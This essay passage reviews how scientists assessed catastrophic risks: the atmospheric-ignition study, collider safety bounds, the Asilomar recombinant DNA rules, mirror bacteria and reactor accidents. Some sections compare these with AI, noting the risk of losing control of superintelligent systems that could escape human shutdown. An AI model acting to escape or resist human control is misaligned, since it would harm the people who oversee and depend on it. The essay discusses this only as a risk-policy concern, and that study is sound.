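The conclusion of LA-602 is less confident than this suggests. The physicists wrote that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. But they admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled. They also warned that even a fire that died out after a few hundred metres might spread catastrophic radioactive contamination around the world. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

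### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the magazine *American Weekly* published an interview with Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Adrian Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, examined this claim in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. LA-602 does not contain a probability of catastrophe or any basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe replied that the analysis was definitive and that it made no sense to speak of probabilities, because no plausible bomb could create the necessary conditions. He suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top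 of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

Bethe's explanation fits the documents better than Buck's story, but Bethe also expressed more certainty than LA-602 did. As far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported. If so, a senior leader of the project considered three in a million to be roughly the largest acceptable chance of ending the world, at least in wartime. Kent adds that the figure caused no controversy when it appeared.

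### Castle Bravo

Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, or asked a second group to analyse the problem independently.

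His evidence that such checks mattered is the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954. Bravo was a hydrogen bomb with lithium fuel. Its designers at Los Alamos expected only one form of lithium, lithium-6, to contribute to the explosion, but the other form, lithium-7, contributed more energy than lithium-6 did. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

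Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, yet the same laboratory later made such an error in its calculation for Bravo, a related problem, with more time and more knowledge of fusion. However, Bravo's designers wanted an accurate prediction, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit and so deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. This protects against using a wrong value for a known reaction, but much less against overlooking a reaction, which was the mistake with Bravo.

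### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

A particle collider drives beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. A letter writer in *Scientific American* asked whether it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned a different possibility, the strangelet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that the strangelet controversy seems to have started with this attempt to reassure people.

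Brookhaven's director asked a committee to review three scenarios:

- **Strangelets** are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei, and a negatively charged one might attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet.
- **A microscopic black hole** might survive, sink into the Earth and gradually swallow it.
- **Vacuum decay** could follow if empty space is not in its lowest energy state, since a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

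Wilczek was one of the four committee members. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory. For a strangelet to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk and last long enough in very small lumps, and the strangelet would have to be negatively charged and possible to make in a collision. They thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using one model of how particles clump together, they estimated a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would produce a typical dangerous strangelet in its lifetime.

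### The cosmic-ray argument

The committee also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei with as much energy as a collider can supply. They have been striking each other, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy moons or stars, astronomers should see the results, but they have seen none.

For vacuum decay, physicists had calculated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had already taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

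The bound on strangelets comes from the Moon's survival. Roughly 10²⁸ sufficiently energetic collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon's surface over its lifetime. Most strangelets made there would break apart before coming to rest, so Jaffe and colleagues reduced the number by a factor of a million, to 10²². Since the Moon still exists, the chance that a single collision produces a dangerous strangelet is unlikely to be much above 10⁻²². For RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the total chance is then at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

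The result depends on which natural collisions count as similar to RHIC's. Heavier nuclei and higher energies are rarer in cosmic rays, so a stricter comparison leaves fewer trials. The last column multiplies each bound by Kent's world population of six billion:

| Collisions on the Moon that count | Effective trials | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
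| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at the older energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 | No limit |

The committee took the first row most seriously because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies. The last row, which comes closest to reproducing conditions at RHIC, provides no reassurance.

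Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had noticed a bigger problem with using the Moon's survival as evidence that colliders are safe. The Moon is a stationary target for cosmic rays, so a strangelet made in the middle of a collision there would fly on at nearly the speed of light and almost certainly shatter. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest and might survive.

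They therefore looked to space, where two cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed a star, and then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues calculated from this that the chance of making a slow strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, which limits the chance over RHIC's ten years to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

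This bound also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to start growing inside a laboratory wall but decay in space long before a star formed around it. Kent discusses ways the limits could fail in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, and the Brookhaven committee accepted that no purely empirical limit covers every case. But the committee pointed out that a gap in the astronomical evidence does not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. The theoretical arguments against them are unaffected, as Kent agrees.

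### Kent's 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent showed that this was a mistake. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so the bound is consistent with near-certain destruction in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven paper had a similar problem. Its weakest strangelet bound was about one in 10,000, which the committee described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee refined its figures, withdrew the description and no longer claimed to judge what level of risk was acceptable.

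Kent then asked what a good bound would be. Multiplying 2 × 10⁻⁸ by six billion people gives 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Risk analysts normally consider a small chance of an enormous loss at least as bad as a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths, so on that view a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ should be unacceptable too.

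He also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which treat a yearly chance above one in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard requires a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who would otherwise live during the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent's figure of 120 deaths is indeed easy to misread, since it is an upper limit and, as he says himself, the true risk could be zero. Others objected that such strict limits would stop much useful research. Kent accepted that the benefits of an experiment can justify a risk, but argued that its supporters must then make that case openly instead of calling the risk negligible.

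Kent's criticism shows that the astronomical bounds were not enough on their own. He did not establish that RHIC was dangerous, because he deliberately left aside the theoretical arguments, which the committee regarded as the main case for safety.

### Why survival is weak evidence

A simpler version of the cosmic-ray argument, that such disasters must be very rare because the Earth has existed for more than four billion years, is flawed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) explained in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people can only observe that their own planet has survived. If vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone still alive would live in one of the rare lucky regions and would see the same long history that we do.

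A better test uses things that could have been destroyed without killing the observer. Mercury, Mars and Neptune still pull on the other planets as ordinary planets should, and astronomers can see very old stars. This test works for black holes and strangelets, but not for vacuum decay, which travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, few regions would last long, and most civilisations would appear early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen to a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven paper's estimate that natural processes would trigger these events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators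 could, they calculated an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators.

Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* rejects this as a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is just as likely to last four billion years as one that forms early, so its formation date reveals nothing about how often catastrophes strike. The argument works only if catastrophes can also ruin a region before its planets form. A black hole or strangelet would probably not stay in a region for billions of years until a planet formed there.

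Vacuum decay might satisfy this condition, because a region that had already decayed could presumably never form a habitable planet. Kent does not discuss vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. His second objection, which is harder to avoid, is that on sufficiently cautious assumptions the Brookhaven paper supports a factor of only ten instead of a thousand, which weakens the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

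### Allowing for a flawed argument

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case overlooked the survival problem. Ord and colleagues used this episode to argue that a safety report gives the probability of disaster assuming its argument is sound, whereas the public needs a probability that also accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways:

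P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". A report that puts the risk at one in a billion supplies only P(X|A) = 10⁻⁹. Suppose that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does:

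P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had given a figure of 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, who studied the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke at an Oxford conference of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, though physicists had published no odds. Few people could be sure enough that they had made no mistake to justify a figure that low.

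The true rate of flawed papers may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but many flawed papers are never retracted. According to one statistical model, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heat. The model may leave something out, as with Castle Bravo. Or somebody may make a slip, as when NASA lost a Mars probe because one team used imperial units and another used metric. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the supernova argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

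Discussions of collider risk also contain slips. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) traces a mistaken bound of "one in 5,000" in Johnson's earlier work to the published version of Kent's paper, which Kent has since corrected.

The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand only as an illustration, and they concede that nobody has much idea of the real value for the LHC. It could be far lower, since an arithmetical error in the supernova paper, for example, would not make negatively charged strangelets exist. Under the formula, anyone who quotes a tiny probability of disaster has to explain why the second term is tiny as well, though the formula does not prove that colliders are dangerous.

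One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. "Probing the Improbable" replies that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the risks cancel. The paper also applies the method to its own argument. If there is a 90% chance that this argument is wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ should stand, the combined estimate is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original.

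### How the LHC studies reduced the uncertainty

A second argument can shrink the second term if it is independent of the first argument. In the LHC's case, theorists had assumed that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should lose energy. But some of them had also proposed using colliders to test whether Hawking radiation exists, so critics asked how a safety case could rely on it.

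In 2008 Steven Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments, which Ord and colleagues summarise. Several theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly. If those theories are wrong and the black holes last, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then also have made charged black holes, which matter would have slowed and captured, so the Earth's survival would be evidence that colliders are safe. If the black holes are instead stable and neutral, in some models they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. In the remaining models, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, but astronomers observe white dwarfs much older than this would allow.

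Each argument matters only if the ones before it have failed, so together they are much stronger than any one alone. They are not completely independent, though, because they share some assumptions. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), for instance, assumes that special relativity holds when it compares the LHC with cosmic rays, although this is about as safe as an assumption in physics can be.

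Ord and colleagues praised the black-hole study but did not think the LHC's safety report should settle the question. They considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion. To stay within that limit, even if the chance that the report was flawed was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, although they thought further independent checks could provide one.

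### Why AI has no comparable calculation

The ignition calculation worked because the physicists knew what air consists of and how electrons radiate energy at high temperatures. When they lacked a measurement, they could assume a value that exaggerated the danger and still find that the air would lose energy faster than fusion released it. Nobody knows of an equivalent calculation for AI. No physical law connects the design of an AI system to the aims it will pursue, or sets a useful upper limit on the harm it could do.

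Cosmic rays have been bombarding the Moon for billions of years, but there is no comparable natural record of advanced AI systems to examine. Tegmark and Bostrom excluded disasters that only become possible with new technology, such as engineered microbes or nanotechnology. The outcome with AI also depends on what developers decide to build and how other people use it, whereas a strangelet would behave the same way whoever ran the collider.

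People therefore have to rely on judgement, as biologists did before their moratorium on recombinant DNA. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this as normal. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to consult, and risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed estimates from experts. The paper also observes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

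If an analyst puts the risk from AI at 10% and has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, the formula for flawed arguments changes the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But nobody could claim that reliability for a forecast about AI. If the chance of a flawed argument is closer to one in two, the formula gives about half the weight to P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which for AI is as hard to estimate as the original risk.

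In 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one. He named this probability the "Compton constant". Compton's figure of three in a million is a poor model for such a calculation, because there is no sign that anyone calculated it. LA-602 is a better model, because it states every assumption and identifies where evidence was lacking, so that other physicists could check the work.

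## Expert judgement without data on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s had no equivalent of the ignition calculation. They had no theory for predicting whether a bacterium with a few borrowed genes could start an epidemic, and they were afraid to do the experiments that might have answered the question. Researchers now face the same difficulty with mirror bacteria, except that the first successful experiment might be impossible to undo. Both kinds of organism would copy themselves, as grey goo would, so a single escape might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

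### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a virus to carry new genes into mammalian cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and planned to add three genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to process a sugar. His group also planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Berg later explained that several scientists feared bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and cause cancer in the people they infected.

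One of them was Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, who telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. Berg asked other colleagues what they thought, and that autumn he postponed the *E. coli* step. Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

Scientists had a little evidence about the virus itself, because SV40 had contaminated some early polio vaccine. At a meeting in January 1973, they reviewed what they knew about the several million people who had received the vaccine and found no sign of a change in cancer rates. This was mildly reassuring about SV40, but it was not evidence about bacteria carrying the virus's genes. At the same meeting, a Yale researcher suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for progress against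 cancer. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the research.

By then the problem extended well beyond Berg's laboratory. In 1972 researchers had found an enzyme that made it much easier to join genes from different organisms, because it cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work.

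In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force and annoyed many scientists, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium.

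### The agreement at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

These scientists knew a great deal about splicing DNA but much less about epidemics, and so about what would happen if the new organisms got out. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. According to Fredrickson, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that no ecologists had attended the meeting.

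According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The conference statement set out four levels of physical containment. It also called for biological containment, which meant working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner championed this idea at the meeting. The conference ruled out some experiments, including work with highly dangerous pathogens.

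With so little data, the risk estimates were partly guesses. For example, one panel put experiments on random fragments of animal DNA in its highest hazard class, and was especially suspicious of mammalian DNA because it seemed more likely to contain something that could infect people. This dismayed researchers, who would have had to compete for a few high-containment laboratories. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the organisers expected such estimates to be intuitive at first and to improve as knowledge grew.

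The scientists also had a reason to agree quickly. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulators, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. Only four or five people voted against the final statement the next day, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

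A day later, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and full guidelines followed in 1976. At a meeting in 1977, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

### What the agenda left out

During the conference, a group called Science for the People circulated an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Later critics complained that the conference had ignored biological weapons, genetic screening, gene therapy and genetically modified food.

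Berg replied that most of these possibilities were still far off, while the scientists had to decide whether planned experiments were dangerous. He thought a similar conference on embryonic stem cells or gene therapy would end in "acrimony and policy stagnation", because people disagree about the underlying values. This is a reasonable defence of the narrow agenda, because people with opposite views on altering human genes could still agree on which laboratory suited a given experiment.

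The defence is weaker for weapons. A sealed laboratory protects against accidents, but not against a government that intends to release what it makes. International law has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, yet the Soviet Union secretly worked on them, as two biologists noted in Think Global Health in 2025.

Berg also claims that the conference won the public's trust, but Fredrickson describes about five years of angry disputes, with town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research through the courts. Congress never passed a restrictive law, though, so the scientists largely kept control of the rules.

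### Mistaken fear or successful precaution

In 2007 Berg said that the members of his committee had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data. In 2015 he said they had believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes both remarks.

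A clean safety record could mean that the organisms were harmless or that the precautions kept them from doing harm. The record for recombinant DNA helps to distinguish these explanations because it includes experiments done after NIH relaxed the rules. Researchers have since done hundreds of millions of experiments, many of them unimaginable in 1975, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. Biologists also learned that DNA moves between species in nature, so the experiments were less unnatural than they had seemed. The fear of ordinary gene splicing was therefore mostly mistaken. The record is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, because scientists continued to restrict those.

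Fredrickson argues that anyone judging Asilomar should disregard the later safety record, because nobody there could have known it. By that standard the moratorium looks sensible, because it delayed some experiments by months and the rules that followed could be loosened as evidence came in.

### Why mirror bacteria might be different

Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA and RNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. People would have to build one, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules of an existing organism at once.

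In December 2024, 38 researchers warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a mirror bacterium could escape many of the defences that stop ordinary bacteria, because those defences depend on molecules fitting together. Immune receptors, for example, have to fit molecules on an invader as a glove fits a hand. In people and other vertebrates, immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps to trigger antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies.

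Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would keep multiplying. The bacteria might not need to be specially adapted to their host, so one strain could infect a wide range of animals and plants.

Outside a host, mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria. They might also resist many of the microbes that eat bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce. They could then spread like an invasive species with few predators and repeatedly infect people, animals and crops.

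Food would be the main handicap for mirror bacteria, because most of the sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow well on these alone. Adamala and colleagues judge that enough of these nutrients exist in many natural environments, and inside possible hosts, to support common bacteria. Their co-author Deepa Agashe pointed in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* to photosynthetic bacteria, which get their carbon from carbon dioxide, a molecule with no handedness. Genetic engineers could also enable a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary glucose.

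### The case against building one

Some of the authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had doubted that the risk was serious. This makes their warning more credible than one from people with no stake in the research. The group also included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists, who brought much of the expertise that was missing at Asilomar.

A letter in *Science* had already raised the danger in 1992, as Smith (2025) recalled in *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject. The 2024 warning added a detailed study, a technical report of about 300 pages. According to McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the report warns that mirror organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction".

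Adamala and colleagues estimate that the ability to build a mirror bacterium is at least a decade away. They give no probability of catastrophe, but say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the dangers are not extraordinary.

Scientists who warn about mirror bacteria reject biological containment, the solution that worked at Asilomar. A mirror bacterium could be made dependent on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. Removing it on purpose would also be comparatively easy once the bacterium existed, so a cell that was safe when handled carefully might still be open to misuse. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could deploy them across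 the whole living world.

Researchers would give up little by not making mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules could serve as longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues therefore want work on individual molecules to continue, but would restrict making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

### Scientific doubts

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. The immune experiments used mirror proteins, and a whole cell might behave differently. According to kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules could make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells as well as easier for it to hide from the immune system. Adamala and colleagues partly answer this point by arguing that a bacterium the body fails to clear could do harm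 simply by growing in its tissues, though how well it would grow there is unknown.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a workshop on these questions in September 2025, at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to promote discussion of the risks. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the views of individual speakers, not a consensus. Several said there was too little evidence to judge the threat. They asked how quickly an immune system would respond, whether natural predators could eat mirror cells, and whether those cells could compete for food. One noted that biologists mostly study organisms that have survived, which may bias their expectations of a new one. Others noted that some mirror-image amino acids and sugars already occur in nature.

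These doubts could lower an estimate of the risk, but they are not evidence that a mirror bacterium would be harmless. Researchers can test some of them with mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces, so unlike the biologists of 1974 they can learn something useful while the ban on the dangerous step stays in place. It is harder to test this way whether a whole mirror cell would survive in soil or seawater.

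### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Scientists acted first. Another meeting took place at Asilomar in 2025, fifty years after the one in February 1975. Afterwards, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In Think Global Health that spring, two of the *Science* authors said that, to their knowledge, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

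Funders have some influence over mirror-life research. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*, the US National Science Foundation gave two grants linked to mirror life in 2019, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, has said it will not support attempts to create mirror organisms.

Governments have moved more slowly. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, urged the United States in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* to start early on laws and treaties because they take so long. They also want it to work with China, since an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. But governments had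 not yet set out policy responses as of 31 July 2026, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

Governments may since have moved towards restrictions. In October 2026 RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reported that US government documents now mentioned "mirror organisms", that the White House might be preparing limits on dangerous biological research, and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had been due to discuss a ban on mirror life in September. Even if these reports are correct, they don't show that a ban has been adopted.

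### How far AI resembles either case

The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium were doing the research themselves, and many relied on public grants. Once NIH made the Asilomar rules a condition of funding, it could enforce them without a new law. Kate Adamala, first author of the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in building mirror cells had likewise agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

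Most leading AI developers are companies that raise their own money, so no research funder has comparable power over them. In 2023 an open letter signed by prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called for a moratorium on frontier AI development. That December, AI Impacts noted that no moratorium seemed to have followed. A company that stops also gives up far more than Berg or the mirror biologists did. Berg postponed an experiment, and the mirror biologists abandoned a distant goal with few unique benefits, but a frontier model is an AI company's main product.

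The three cases suggest, but cannot prove, that a pause depends more on how many groups must agree and what they would give up than on how dangerous they think the work is. Berg's committee privately thought the danger was probably close to zero, yet scientists paused. In a survey that AI Impacts cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and development continued.

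Mirror biologists also have a fairly clear place to stop. Some speakers at the National Academies workshop suggested drawing the line at a mirror ribosome, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Others thought that many obstacles would remain after that step, but the proposed line is still an identifiable object. AI capabilities grow by degrees, and developers haven't agreed on a comparable stopping point.

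Asilomar's method was to start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence accumulated. This works if early mistakes are small enough to survive. AI developers can use it, and learn from what goes wrong, with systems that people can reliably shut down. With a system that could permanently escape human control, they would be closer to the position of the mirror biologists, because they might learn that the rules were too loose only through a catastrophe.

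## The record of reactor accidents, laboratory escapes and nuclear false alarms

Most technologies have become safer through accidents, because investigators could find out what went wrong. Investigators have studied failures at reactors, biological laboratories and missile warning centres in great detail, and have explained how trained people lost control of systems they thought they understood. None of these technologies is known to have caused a global catastrophe by accident, although an influenza epidemic in 1977 may have come close.

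### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor followed within seconds. But a reactor core still needs cooling after it shuts down, because its radioactive waste products keep decaying and producing heat.

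Backup pumps started, but two valves left closed after maintenance blocked their water. A yellow maintenance tag covered a light that would have warned the operators. They opened the valves after eight minutes, but by then a relief valve that had correctly opened to let off pressure had stuck open, which was a more serious problem. The light for this valve went out when the control system sent the signal to close, whether or not the valve actually closed. The operators therefore thought it was shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

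Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water, but the operators turned them down, and about half the core melted. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, and the gauge they relied on showed a high water level. No instrument measured the level around the core. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind.

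The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also turned down the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but the company did not send any to Three Mile Island before the accident. The presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the operators at Three Mile Island had made serious mistakes, but traced them to poor training, a confusing control room and a belief throughout the industry that the equipment was safe enough.

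Nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident itself. The Kemeny commission expected the escaped radiation to cause either no extra cancers or too few to detect. In 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing and his colleagues argued that lung cancer and leukaemia had risen downwind of the plant, but other researchers had examined the same data and found no convincing link to the accident.

### Chernobyl

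The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had two dangerous design flaws. At low power, its nuclear reaction sped up if the cooling water boiled away, whereas in most Western reactors it slows down. The control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction, also had graphite sections at their lower ends. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power there.

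The staff wanted to test whether a turbine still spinning after a shutdown could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had planned the test for the afternoon of 25 April, but the Kyiv grid controller needed the power and asked them to wait. The delay of about nine hours left the test to a night shift that had not prepared for it.

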